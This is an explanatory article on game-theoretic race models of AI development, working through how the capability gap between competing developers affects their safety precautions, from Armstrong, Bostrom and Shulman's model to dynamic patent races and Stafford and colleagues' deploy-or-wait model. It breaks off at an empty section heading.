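# Capability gaps and safety in dynamic race models: when a larger lead does not mean less risk

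## The simple result: a bigger lead leaves more room for safety

A race model is a mathematical model of a contest in which several parties try to reach a prize first and can go faster by taking less care. Economists wrote the early ones to study firms competing for new technologies and patents. Researchers have since adapted them to the development of powerful artificial intelligence. In these versions, the racers are companies or states, the prize is the profit or power from building such a system first, and carelessness can cause a disaster that harms everyone, including the losers. The models differ in how speed trades off against care. In some, precautions slow a racer down directly. In others, such as the one in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), speed and safety draw on the same limited budget.

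AI companies say they face the same pressure. In February 2026 the AI developer Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties its safeguards to the capabilities of its models. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the company's main justification was that if it slowed down to add safeguards while other developers did not, it would fall behind and less responsible developers might take the lead. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace across the industry so that safety research could catch up. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) responded in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* with a race model of when profit-seeking firms would choose to slow down.

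How dangerous a race becomes depends partly on how close it is. The capability gap, or lead, is how far the racer in front (the leader) is ahead of a racer behind it (the laggard) in the knowledge or capability that wins the race. Common sense suggests that a large gap is good for safety, because the leader can use part of its lead for testing and precautions and still finish first, whereas a racer in a close race would risk losing by doing the same.

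Turning that thought into a prediction takes game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Its central idea is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only its own choice. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) explains it with two friends who favour different coffee shops but care most about sitting together. If both are at the same shop, neither gains by leaving, so meeting at either shop is an equilibrium. An equilibrium is stable, but it need not be an outcome that anyone would have picked. In a race, all the parties may cut corners in equilibrium even though each would prefer that nobody did.

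### The model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave the common-sense view its standard mathematical form. It appeared first as a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, then in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016.

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, which measures how good it is at building AI, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

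Capability and safety are in the same units here. A team that goes from full precautions to none adds one point to its score, so a laggard can close a capability gap of 0.2 by setting its safety 0.2 below the leader's.

The risk a team will take depends on how it feels about losing. Armstrong and colleagues give a team a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) build on the model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* and explain that, for example, *e* = 0.4 means a team regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster.

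Enmity is a team's loss from a rival winning divided by its loss from a disaster, with both losses measured from the value of its own success. Suppose a company values its own success at 10, a rival's success at 6 and a disaster at 0. Its enmity is 4/10, or 0.4. If the company comes to see disaster as much worse, at −10, its enmity falls to 4/20, or 0.2, although its view of the rival has not changed. In this model, fearing disaster more has the same effect as valuing a rival's success more.

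### How much safety the leader can afford

Suppose every team knows every team's capability. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know no team's capability, including their own. Let Δ be the capability gap between the top two teams. The leader has chosen a safety level *s*, and the laggard has two options.

It can stay behind. The leader then wins, its AI succeeds with probability *s*, and the laggard expects (1 − *e*)*s*. Or it can overtake, which requires a safety level just below *s* − Δ. It then wins, and since its AI succeeds only with that probability, it expects just under *s* − Δ. Overtaking pays if

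*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

Taking more precautions than Δ/*e* gives the laggard a reason to undercut the leader, while taking fewer sacrifices safety for no gain, because the leader would have won anyway. So the leader settles at *s* = Δ/*e*, or at full safety if the gap is at least *e*. Armstrong and colleagues report the same formula for the same reason: at that level, the second team's gain from winning no longer makes up for the extra risk it would have to run.

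With *e* = 0.5 and a gap of 0.2, if the leader took full precautions, the laggard could win with a safety level just under 0.8. Its expected payoff would be nearly 0.8, instead of the 0.5 it gets from staying behind. The leader would have to lower its own safety to win again, the laggard would go lower still, and the cycle would repeat. When the leader reaches 0.6, the laggard still gains by undercutting (0.4 against 0.3). At 0.4, the laggard's expected payoff is 0.2 either way, so the undercutting stops. The leader wins with *s* = 0.4, and the probability of disaster is 0.6.

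With a gap of 0.5, the leader can choose full safety without giving the laggard a reason to overtake it. To win, the laggard would have to accept at least an even chance of disaster, so its expected payoff would be no more than the 0.5 it gets from the leader's certain success.

One might wonder why the leader does not creep back up once the laggard has stopped cutting. In the equilibrium with a gap of 0.2, the laggard's own safety stands at 0.2, which makes the two scores equal. If ties go to the more capable team, the leader wins, but any extra precaution would hand the race to the laggard and reduce the leader's payoff from 0.4 to 0.1. (Strictly speaking, lower levels of safety for the leader can also be equilibria, but only if the laggard holds its own safety so low that it would rather lose than win with it. The formula leaves those out.)

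The risk of disaster for a few gaps and levels of enmity follows directly from the formula:

| Gap | *e* = 0.25 | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The risk decreases down each column until it reaches zero, then stays there. The lead a team needs before it can choose full safety depends on the level of enmity.

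The gap also explains why a crowded race is more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues assume each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum *μ*. The average gap between the top two of *n* teams is then *μ*/(*n* + 1), which is a third of the maximum with two teams and a sixth with five. For *μ* = 1 and *e* = 0.5, the average risk of disaster in their model is about 0.42 with two teams and 0.67 with five. The additional teams are no more reckless by nature, but they make it more likely that some team is close behind the leader.

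Roussel and colleagues find part of this result in a different model, described in a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Two states choose only between pausing and racing, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and the harm from a catastrophe can be far greater than the benefit of winning. The temptation to cut corners is again greatest when the states are nearly level. But in some cases the leader pauses and the laggard races, because the laggard sees a small chance of overtaking a rival that has slowed down. That outcome has no counterpart in Armstrong and colleagues' formula, because their leader always keeps just enough speed to stop the laggard from winning by cutting corners.

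### What the result rests on

Five features of the set-up make safety rise steadily with the gap. The teams choose their safety levels once and simultaneously, and their capabilities stay fixed. The highest score always wins, only the winner can cause a disaster, and there is one prize, at the end.

Because each team chooses once and capabilities are fixed, the model leaves out time. A leader that spends half its lead on precautions need not worry that the laggard will make a discovery next month. The laggard cannot wait for such a discovery either, so it can only undercut the leader now or accept defeat. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) object to this whole class of models, including Armstrong and colleagues', because real arms competition has no end date that the parties know in advance. They add that a model without time cannot show whether the threat of future retaliation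 might restrain the racers, or how their incentives will change as the race goes on. In a footnote, Armstrong and colleagues list a dynamic process as a possible refinement, along with uncertain information about capabilities and enmity that differs from team to team.

In the top row of the table, two equally matched teams are certain to cause a disaster even at mild enmity, because the highest score always wins. The smallest cut in safety turns certain defeat into certain victory, so both teams keep cutting until they reach zero. This is hard to believe as a forecast. Theorists call a contest decisive when a small advantage in performance greatly raises the chance of winning, and this contest is as decisive as possible. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. If luck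 plays a part, near-equals gain less from each small cut, but a leader can no longer use its lead to guarantee victory, and a team some way behind still has a chance of winning.

The assumption that only the winner can do harm is stronger than it looks. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models a contest between AI developers in which every player has an independent chance of causing a disaster, and also considers an alternative in which only the winner can cause one. If two players each avoid disaster with probability 0.9, the world is safe with probability 0.9 when only the winner matters, but 0.81 when both do. The second figure drops much further if one of the players is reckless. When both matter, a careful leader with a huge lead offers no protection against a laggard whose systems are dangerous whether or not they come first.

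With a single prize at the end, a lead matters only for winning the race. Once the leader is far enough ahead to hold off the laggard, it can use the rest of its lead for precautions without giving anything up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, firms earn profits throughout the race, and a firm earns more the further its rival trails. Slowing down then costs the leader money even when nobody threatens its position.

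### Three other shapes

In the simple model, risk falls as the gap grows and never rises, so the relation between them is monotonic. In a non-monotonic relation, safety falls and then rises as the gap grows, or the reverse. Models that drop some of the five assumptions can produce either kind of relation, and three results in particular contradict or complicate the simple one.

In some models the risk is highest when the gap is moderate. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, compares the racers to runners near the finish. Runners who are level have a fair chance of winning honestly and little reason to cheat if they might be caught, and those who are far behind give up. A runner who is only somewhat behind can still win, but only by cheating. The paper finds this pattern when enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, so in that case the shared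 risk falls when the laggard catches up. At moderate enmity it finds that a close race is more dangerous, which agrees with Armstrong and colleagues.

Risk can also rise monotonically with the lead. If a lead earns money while the race is still going, a leader that pauses lets its rival catch up and loses those earnings, and the larger the lead, the more it stands to lose. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader may therefore prefer to keep racing despite a continuing risk of disaster.

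The gap between racers can affect agreements as well as the precautions each racer chooses on its own. In a preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager study a bargain in which the laggard gives up one dangerous line of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They find that when the rewards of coming first are high, such a bargain can prevent a race only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. A laggard that is too far behind cannot compel the leader to make a deal.

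## Races with several steps, chance discoveries and changing leads

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team moves once and the lead does not change. In most research, companies make discoveries one after another, rivals react to the news, and a company that was behind can take the lead. By the early 1980s, economists were modelling such races to find out whether several firms would keep competing for a patent or all but one would soon drop out.

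### Solving a race backwards

The state of a dynamic race is the set of facts at a given moment on which the racers' next choices depend. If two racers compete for a prize that goes to the first to complete a number of research steps, the state is the number of steps each still needs. At 1–2, the leader needs one more step and the laggard needs two. The gap is one step, the same as at 9–10.

Working backwards means solving the race from its last states to its first. At 1–1 whoever makes the next discovery wins, so it is fairly easy to work out how hard each racer will try and what it can expect to gain. The 1–2 state can be solved next, because the next discovery either ends the race or turns it into 1–1. The solution for 1–2 then makes it possible to solve 2–2 and 1–3, and so on back to the start. At every state, each racer's choice therefore takes account of the choices both racers would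 make later.

A strategy in such a race is a rule that gives a choice for every state, including states the race may never reach. Strategies form a Markov perfect equilibrium when they depend only on the current state and are best replies to each other from every state. "Markov" refers to the first condition, under which racers at 2–3 act the same way however they got there. "Perfect" refers to the second, which rules out empty threats. For example, a laggard might declare that it will never give up, hoping that the leader will. But if the laggard would expect to lose more than it gained by continuing, it would quit, so the leader can ignore the declaration.

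### How much the next step matters

A simple example in which the racers make no choices shows how pressure changes during a race. Each step goes to either racer with probability 1/2, and the first to complete its steps wins the prize. At 1–2, the leader needs one more step and its rival needs two. The leader wins at once with probability 1/2, and otherwise the race moves to 1–1, where each racer wins half the time. The leader's chance of winning from 1–2 is therefore 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. The same reasoning gives the leader 7/8 at 1–3 and 11/16 at 2–3.

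The stake in the next step is how much a racer's chance of winning depends on who takes it. At 1–2, the leader is certain to win if it takes the step and has a 1/2 chance of winning if the laggard does, so its stake is 1/2. The laggard has the same stake, since any increase in one racer's chance of winning reduces the other's by the same amount.

| State | Gap | Leader's chance if it takes the step | Leader's chance if the laggard takes it | Stake |
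|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2–2 | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 3–3 | 0 | 11/16 | 5/16 | 3/8 |
| 1–2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2–3 | 1 | 7/8 | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| 1–3 | 2 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

(In a tie, the "leader" is either racer.)

The stake is higher at 1–2, where one racer leads, than at 3–3, where the racers are level. It also rises from 3/8 at 3–3 to 1 at 1–1, although the gap is zero in both cases. So the gap alone does not determine the pressure, which also depends on the distance to the finish. A discovery does not always reduce the pressure either. If the race goes from 2–2 to 1–2, one racer takes the lead, but the stake on the next step stays the same.

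### Who works harder

Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, a doctoral thesis at Oxford, lets the racers choose their effort. A racer that works harder is likely to complete its next step sooner, but its costs rise with the square of its effort. Working backwards, Vickers finds that a racer's best effort equals the amount by which its expected payoff would rise if it completed the next step. His results for a race of up to three steps, as multiples of the value of the prize, are:

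| State | Leader's effort | Laggard's effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 1.33 |
| 2–2 | 0.359 | 0.359 | 0.72 |
| 3–3 | 0.299 | 0.299 | 0.60 |
| 1–2 | 0.378 | 0.250 | 0.63 |
| 2–3 | 0.308 | 0.190 | 0.50 |
| 1–3 | 0.170 | 0.069 | 0.24 |

Total effort follows much the same pattern as the stakes in the coin-toss example, and again it is slightly higher at 1–2 than at 3–3. The leader works harder than the laggard at every gap because it has more to gain from its next step. At 1–2, the leader's next step wins the whole prize, while the laggard's only brings it level at 1–1. There the two work so hard that research costs use up a third of the prize, and each racer expects only a third for itself.

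Because the leader works harder, it wins about 80% of races from 1–2, where it needs one more step and its rival needs two, compared with 75% when each step is a coin toss. A lucky first discovery can therefore largely decide a race between equals. Economists call this the discouragement effect, in which the laggard has less reason to try and so becomes less of a threat to the leader.

However, a racer that takes a one-step lead by moving from 3–3 to 2–3 works slightly harder than before. Its effort drops sharply only at 1–3, when it leads by two steps.

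Vickers also solves a tug-of-war, in which the prize goes to the first racer to get a certain number of steps ahead, so the state of the race depends only on the gap. With a lead of one step, the leader works as hard as it would in a tie and the laggard half as hard. With a lead of two steps, the leader works half as hard as in a tie and the laggard an eighth as hard. The leader's chance of making the next discovery is 2/3 with a one-step lead, 4/5 with two and 8/9 with three.

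Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, report the same two patterns for a one-dimensional race, whose state is a single number. The leader makes more effort than the follower, and efforts rise as the gap narrows. For a two-dimensional race, they establish these patterns only under certain conditions. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, study a two-stage race with chance discoveries. The leader again does more research than the follower, and both firms increase their efforts if the follower catches up.

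### When a small head start ends the race

In Vickers's races, the laggard slows down but never stops. In other models it quits, sometimes when it is only slightly behind. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) starts with two firms that do research at the same fixed pace. A firm's experience is the time it has spent on the problem, and more experience makes it more likely to make the discovery soon. Research loses money at first and becomes profitable only later. The prize is big enough to make up for the early losses if one firm does the research, but not if both do.

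Suppose two firms are racing to make a discovery that comes by chance, and firm A starts a week before firm B. In equilibrium B drops out at once, even though its chance of making the discovery is almost as good as A's. If both firms kept going, A would eventually have enough experience to expect a profit from then on, even with B still in the race. B, a week behind, would still expect a loss at that point. A would certainly stay, so B would have to leave. B can foresee this, so it has no reason to pay for research in the meantime.

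Fudenberg and colleagues call this ε-preemption, after the mathematical symbol for a tiny quantity. It depends on B never being able to catch up in experience while A keeps working. A follower stays in the race only if it has some hope of becoming the favourite, and a decent chance of winning from behind is not enough.

The result also depends on ruling out empty threats. If firms could commit in advance to doing research whatever happened, the less experienced firm could commit first and drive out the more experienced one.

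This can happen even in a race that involves no luck. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985), two racers move towards a finishing line, and the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Vickers's thesis gives the argument using a version in which the racers take turns and choose how far to move each time.

Suppose A can cover at most 3 units in one move without spending more than the prize is worth to it, and B can cover at most 2. A is 3 units from the finish and B is 2.5. B cannot finish in one move without overspending, and if it takes two, A will finish in between. So B never moves, even though it is closer to the finish, and A can proceed as if it had no rival. If B were 2 units away instead, either racer could finish in one move, and whichever had the next turn would win.

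A racer that values the prize more or is better at research may be able to cover more ground, so the distance between two racers can be a poor measure of who is ahead. Vickers lists four factors that decide the winner: the value each racer puts on the prize, how heavily it discounts the future, its efficiency and its distance from the finish.

### How a laggard can overtake

Leapfrogging means that a laggard overtakes the leader, often with one discovery. Fudenberg and colleagues use the word for overtaking in accumulated knowledge, not for getting lucky with the final discovery, and they describe two ways it can happen.

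In one model, the race has two stages, and firms must make a preliminary invention before they can work on a product that they can patent. Firm A still has its head start, but firm B may make the preliminary invention first. B's chance of final success then jumps above A's, and the difference can be large enough to make A quit. The chance of overtaking A gives B a reason to join the race. Depending on the costs and the prize, B may drop out at the start, stay for a while and leave if neither firm has succeeded, or carry on unless A makes the preliminary invention early enough.

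The other way is to move without the leader noticing. In another of their models, a firm can advance zero, one or two steps in each period, and it sees its rival's move only after the period ends. Two steps cost more than twice as much as one, so a firm without rivals would always take one.

Suppose the prize is worth 10, a single step costs 1 and a double step costs 3, and the state is 1–2, so the leader is one step from the finish and the laggard is two. The first firm to finish wins. If both finish in the same period, the one that has gone further wins, and a coin toss settles an exact tie. If the leader were sure to take one step, the laggard would take two and have an even chance of the prize. If the leader were sure to take two, the laggard would quit. But once the laggard had quit, the leader would take only one step to save money.

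In the only stable outcome, both sides randomize their moves. In this example, the leader takes the cheap single step 60% of the time, and the laggard makes its dash 40% of the time. The laggard therefore draws level 24% of the time and wins the prize 12% of the time. On average, its winnings just cover its costs.

In general, firms that are level and near enough to the finish both run at full speed. A firm that is one step behind sometimes tries to catch up, and one that is two or more steps behind drops out. How far a firm can fall behind before it drops out depends on how quickly the firms see each other's progress. If the periods are half as long, a firm drops out when it is more than half a step behind. As the delay approaches zero, a tiny head start again decides the race.

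Doraszelski (2003) argued that existing models did not fit the race to sequence the human genome. Celera Genomics, a private company, began as the underdog, and on his account it completed a draft in 2000 and beat the publicly funded Human Genome Project. In "memoryless" races, past research gives nobody an advantage, so no racer is ever really behind. In multistage races, he wrote, the laggard gives way to the leader. One upset is weak evidence against a model that includes luck, since the laggard at 1–2 in Vickers's race wins about one time in five, but it is a reason not to assume that falling behind always discourages a racer.

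### A race without a finish

In the models so far, a racer that gets far enough ahead can count on reaching the prize. In Hörner's *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead* (2004), no lead ends the race. Two firms innovate repeatedly, and as in the tug-of-war, the state is just the gap between them, measured in innovations.

Hörner finds that competition is generally not fiercest when the firms are closest. A firm invests either when it is sufficiently far ahead, to outdistance its rival and make its lead last, or when it is behind, to regain the lead. So the relation between the gap and effort can be the opposite of that in races with a finishing line, where effort is highest when competitors are nearly equal.

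The better model for AI depends on whether a single system decides the race. If companies profit mainly from staying ahead for as long as possible, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a perpetual race is the closer match. Some race models of AI instead assume a decisive final prize, in which case the distance to that prize matters a great deal.

### Skipping safety in short and long races

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) includes a choice about safety, which the patent races leave out. Two racers must complete *W* rounds of development to win a prize *B*. In each round, a racer can follow safety precautions at a cost *c*, or ignore them at no cost and move *s* times as fast. The racers also share a benefit *b* in every round, in proportion to their speed. A racer that ignores safety may be caught and lose its benefit for that round. If it ignores safety throughout, it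 has a probability *p* of a disaster that wipes out all its gains. Ignoring safety half the time halves that probability.

Han and colleagues simulate a population in which racers tend to copy strategies that have done well instead of calculating an equilibrium. A racer can always be safe, always be unsafe, or start safe and then do whatever its rival did in the previous round.

Whether the prize or the per-round benefit matters more depends on how long the race lasts. With a prize of 10,000 and a benefit of 4 per round, the prize is worth 100 per round if the race lasts 100 rounds, but only 0.01 per round if it lasts a million. The next table shows a racer's average payoff per round, calculated from the model's payoff formulas with *c* = 1, *s* = 1.5, *p* = 0.6 and a 10% chance of being caught in each round.

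| Racer | Rival | 100 rounds | 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 51.0 | 1.005 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 60.9 | 0.870 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 0.8 | 0.840 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 30.8 | 0.795 |

The short and long races differ only in the distance to the prize, and the disaster is equally likely in both. In the short race, a racer does better by ignoring safety whatever its rival does, although two safe racers would each earn more than two unsafe ones. In the long race, a racer does better by taking precautions whatever its rival does.

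For short races, Han and colleagues derive two thresholds for the risk of disaster, *p*, given an unsafe racer's speed, *s*. Racers as a group do better with precautions if *p* > 1 − 1/*s*, but safe behaviour spreads only if *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*). The 3 comes from adding up what each strategy earns against both kinds of rival. A safe racer gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one, while an unsafe racer gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one. The unsafe racer's total is three times as large, before allowing for its speed and the risk of disaster. With *s* = 1.5, the group is better off with precautions once the risk exceeds 0.33, but the population moves towards ignoring them until the risk reaches 0.78. Adding more racers widens the range between the two thresholds.

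Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, later studied the same game on networks. Unsafe behaviour became less common in both short and long races when a few racers had many rivals and most had few. Giving every racer the same small number of rivals made almost no difference.

Some of this depends on Han and colleagues averaging payoffs per round, which makes finishing early a gain in itself, even if both racers speed up equally. That is why they conclude that racers can be too careful when the risk is low, and that in long races it may be worth encouraging them to take more risk. Their measure of welfare is the racers' average payoff, so it leaves out harm to anyone outside the race. The strategies also take no account of who is ahead, so the model shows how the length of a race affects safety but not how the gap between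 racers does.

### From effort to safety

All the papers in this section measure effort, except those by Han and colleagues and Cimpeanu and colleagues. High effort need not mean low safety, because a company in a hurry can hire more safety testers as well as more engineers. If effort and precautions compete for the same staff and computing power, the effort table for Vickers's race suggests that near-equals close to the finish will be the most careless. It also suggests that the leader will be more careless than the laggard, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model the laggard takes fewer precautions. If effort and precautions do not compete, the table gives no information about care.

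A model of safety must also specify how the danger arises. Two races in Vickers's model can both have four steps left in total, one split 2–2 between the racers and the other 1–3. His effort rates imply that the lopsided race lasts about 1.4 times as long on average, because both racers work hard in the level one. But the level race gets through about 2.4 steps before somebody wins, compared with about 1.4 in the lopsided race. The lopsided race is therefore riskier if the danger comes from powerful but poorly understood systems being in use, month after month, until the race ends, while the level race is riskier if the danger comes from each new step.

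A firm that loses a patent race loses its research budget, but a racer that might cause a catastrophe has a further reason to hold back. The strength of that reason depends on the racer's enmity.

Finally, a laggard can do more than work harder or slow down. It can deploy a system before it is safe, or bet on a research path that will probably fail but would put it in the lead if it worked. A model in which developers choose only how much effort to make leaves out both options, which a laggard could take even while spending less overall.

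## The laggard who cuts corners and the laggard who gives up

In Stafford and colleagues' race model, each racer decides in every period whether to use the technology it has or wait until it has learned to use it more safely. A laggard can therefore use a technology before understanding it.

Their draft dates from November 2022. As of July 2026, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) still cites that version.

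One of the draft's historical examples shows this kind of choice. President Eisenhower gave American commanders in Europe the authority to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, so that a breakdown in communications would not stop them from acting. This improved America's chances of stopping an invasion but, as Eisenhower knew, also made it more likely that somebody down the chain of command would start a nuclear war by mistake.

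### Deploy now or wait

Two states race to use a new technology, and the first to use it successfully gains a decisive advantage over the other. The technology could be a weapon, or an AI system for cyberattacks or intelligence analysis. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and can see the other's level. At the end of every period, a state below level 3 moves up one level with probability α, whatever its rival does. A laggard may therefore catch up or overtake through luck, but it cannot speed up its research by spending more.

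Before the period ends, both racers choose simultaneously. Each can wait or deploy any version of the technology up to its own level. A racer at level 2, for example, can deploy version 2, which is at the limit of its knowledge, or version 1, which is less capable but which it understands better.

A deployment can win the race, cause a disaster that harms both states, or have no effect. The chance of disaster is δ₀ if a racer deploys at the limit of its knowledge and a lower δ₁ if it deploys one level below the limit. The chance of no effect is σ₁ for version 1 and a lower σ₂ for version 2. The remaining probability is the chance of winning. A racer at level 3 has mastered the technology, so it cannot cause a disaster, and it wins if it gets to deploy.

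The table takes δ₀ = 0.11, δ₁ = 0.01 and σ₂ = 0.75 from one of the paper's charts. That chart varies σ₁, so the table uses σ₁ = 0.86, an illustrative value that satisfies the paper's assumptions.

| Racer's knowledge | Version it deploys | Wins | Causes a disaster | Comes to nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 1 (its limit) | 3% | 11% | 86% |
| Level 2 | 1 (cautious) | 13% | 1% | 86% |
| Level 2 | 2 (its limit) | 14% | 11% | 75% |

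If both racers deploy in the same period, the one with the more capable version tries first. If they deploy the same version, a coin toss decides the order. The second racer tries only if the first attempt comes to nothing, and if both attempts come to nothing, the race continues.

The winner's payoff is 0, the loser's is −*e*, and a disaster gives both racers −1. Adding 1 to each number produces the payoffs in Armstrong and colleagues' model, so enmity means the same thing in both. Stafford and colleagues assume that *e* is less than 1, which means that losing is always better than a disaster. (A race that never ends also costs each racer something, but less than defeat.)

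Research is free and payoffs do not shrink with delay, so the only drawback of waiting is that the rival may win or cause a disaster in the meantime. If both racers wait until one of them reaches level 3, the race ends with no risk.

Stafford and colleagues predict what the racers will do by looking for Markov perfect equilibria in which both racers follow the same rule and neither randomizes. There may be several, since two rivals might both hold back if each expects the other to, or both deploy if each expects that instead. When there are several, the paper uses the equilibrium with the lowest overall probability of disaster. Its results therefore describe the best case, and real rivals may fail to coordinate on it. In the paper's calculations, the best and worst equilibria differ most when the temptation to cut corners is moderate.

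### A tie and a gap compared

When the racers are tied at level 2 and both deploy version 1 in every period, each attempt has a 14% chance of ending the race, made up of a 13% chance of victory and a 1% chance of disaster. Attempts that don't end the race only postpone the result, so the probability that it ends in disaster is 0.01/0.14, or about 7%.

If one racer is back at level 1, the leader still deploys version 1 cautiously. The laggard also deploys version 1, but that version is at the limit of its knowledge, so its attempts end in disaster 11% of the time and in victory only 3% of the time. A coin toss decides who goes first, so on average the two make the same number of attempts. The chance that the race ends in disaster is therefore (0.11 + 0.01)/(0.14 + 0.14), or about 43%. The leader wins about 46% of such races and the laggard about 11%.

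These figures are calculated from the paper's assumptions, and Stafford and colleagues do not report them. The calculation takes the racers' choices as given and ignores progress in knowledge. Including progress makes little difference at the rate in the paper's chart, where each racer has a 1% chance of moving up a level in each period. The risk is then 6.8% in the tie and 41% in the gap, because a racer occasionally reaches level 3 before a deployment ends the race.

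In both cases the two racers use equally capable technology, but the laggard understands it better in one than in the other. Armstrong and colleagues' model gives the opposite ranking, because there the smallest cut in safety can decide a close race. Here, a racer at level 2 that switches from version 1 to version 2 raises its chance of winning on a given attempt only from 13% to 14%, but raises its chance of causing a disaster from 1% to 11%. It also gets the first try, but with these numbers that is not enough to make the switch worthwhile.

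### When gambling pays

A laggard would choose this gamble only if it badly wanted to avoid defeat. Suppose the leader is deploying version 1 cautiously. If the laggard stays out, the leader wins 93% of the time and causes a disaster 7% of the time. If the laggard also deploys, its chance of losing to the leader falls to 46%, but most of that reduction is offset by a higher chance of disaster.

| Laggard's choice | Laggard wins | Leader wins | Disaster | Laggard's payoff at *e* = 0.5 | Laggard's payoff at *e* = 0.9 |
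|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays out | 0% | 93% | 7% | −0.54 | −0.91 |
| Deploys version 1 | 11% | 46% | 43% | −0.66 | −0.85 |

At an enmity of 0.5, the laggard does better by staying out. At 0.9, defeat is almost as bad as disaster, so an 11% chance of victory is worth the risk of disaster.

The switching point has a simple formula. Each attempt ends the race with the same probability, 1 − σ₁, whichever racer makes it. The laggard's own attempt costs it δ₀ on average, because it loses 1 if there is a disaster and nothing if it wins. The leader's attempt costs the laggard δ₁ for the possible disaster plus *e*(1 − σ₁ − δ₁) for the possible defeat. The laggard wants to make attempts of its own if they cost it less than the leader's, so it deploys if

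*e*(1 − σ₁ − δ₁) > δ₀ − δ₁.

With the numbers above, this requires an enmity of more than 0.10/0.13, or about 0.77. Allowing for the 1% chance of progress raises the switching point to about 0.79.

The paper illustrates enmity with the example of a weapon that the United States is developing. Britain would be unlikely to sacrifice safety to get it first, because an American success would not be much of a loss for Britain. Russia might, because it would strongly prefer to have the weapon before the United States does.

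### Three regions

Stafford and colleagues show in their Proposition 2 that, in general, whether the tie or the gap is more dangerous depends on the product *e*(1 − σ₁). The second factor is the chance that version 1 ends the race on one attempt. They call this chance "low-tech performance" and vary it while holding the disaster probabilities fixed, so a higher value means only that version 1 is better at winning.

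When *e*(1 − σ₁) is at most 2δ₁, nobody deploys before level 3. If both racers wait in a tie, each wins half the time, so each expects a payoff of −*e*/2. A racer that deploys version 1 once and then goes back to waiting accepts a chance δ₁ of disaster in return for a chance 1 − σ₁ of ending the race and escaping the expected loss of *e*/2. This is worthwhile only if (1 − σ₁)*e*/2 is greater than δ₁, that is, if *e*(1 − σ₁) is greater than 2δ₁. A laggard has even less reason to deploy at such low enmity, because its attempts are more dangerous.

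Above 2δ₁, level racers deploy version 1 cautiously, and the outcome depends on the laggard, which waits up to a further threshold, τ, and deploys at its limit beyond that. The next table shows the three regions, with an example of each. The percentages are calculated from the model's rules, using the numbers above and a 1% chance of progress per period.

| *e*(1 − σ₁) | What the racers do | Example | Risk in a tie | Risk in a gap |
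|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 2δ₁ | Everyone waits for level 3 | *e* = 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| Between 2δ₁ and τ | Level racers deploy cautiously and a laggard waits | *e* = 0.5 | 6.8% | 6.7% |
| Above τ | Level racers deploy cautiously and a laggard deploys at its limit | *e* = 0.9 | 6.8% | 41% |

In the middle region, the tie is riskier than the gap, as common sense suggests, but the difference is negligible in this example. A leader with no active rival deploys version 1 just as level racers do, and its attempts are just as safe. The race takes slightly longer when only one racer deploys, which gives the leader a little more time to reach level 3. The difference is larger just above the lower threshold, at an enmity of about 0.15. There, level racers deploy but a leader still waits, and the laggard draws level only about half the time, so the gap is about half as risky as the tie. The reversal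 at high enmity is much bigger, with the risk falling from 41% to about 7% if the laggard catches up.

Proposition 2 requires cautious deployment to be safe enough (low δ₁). Deployment at the limit, δ₀, must be safe enough that a laggard with high enmity will try it, yet dangerous enough that level racers prefer the cautious version. The rate of progress, α, must be either low enough or high enough. Calculations for many other parameter values suggest that a tie is at least as safe as a gap whenever enmity and low-tech performance are high enough, provided that δ₀ is not too far above δ₁ and version 2 is not too ineffective.

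### The laggard who is too far behind

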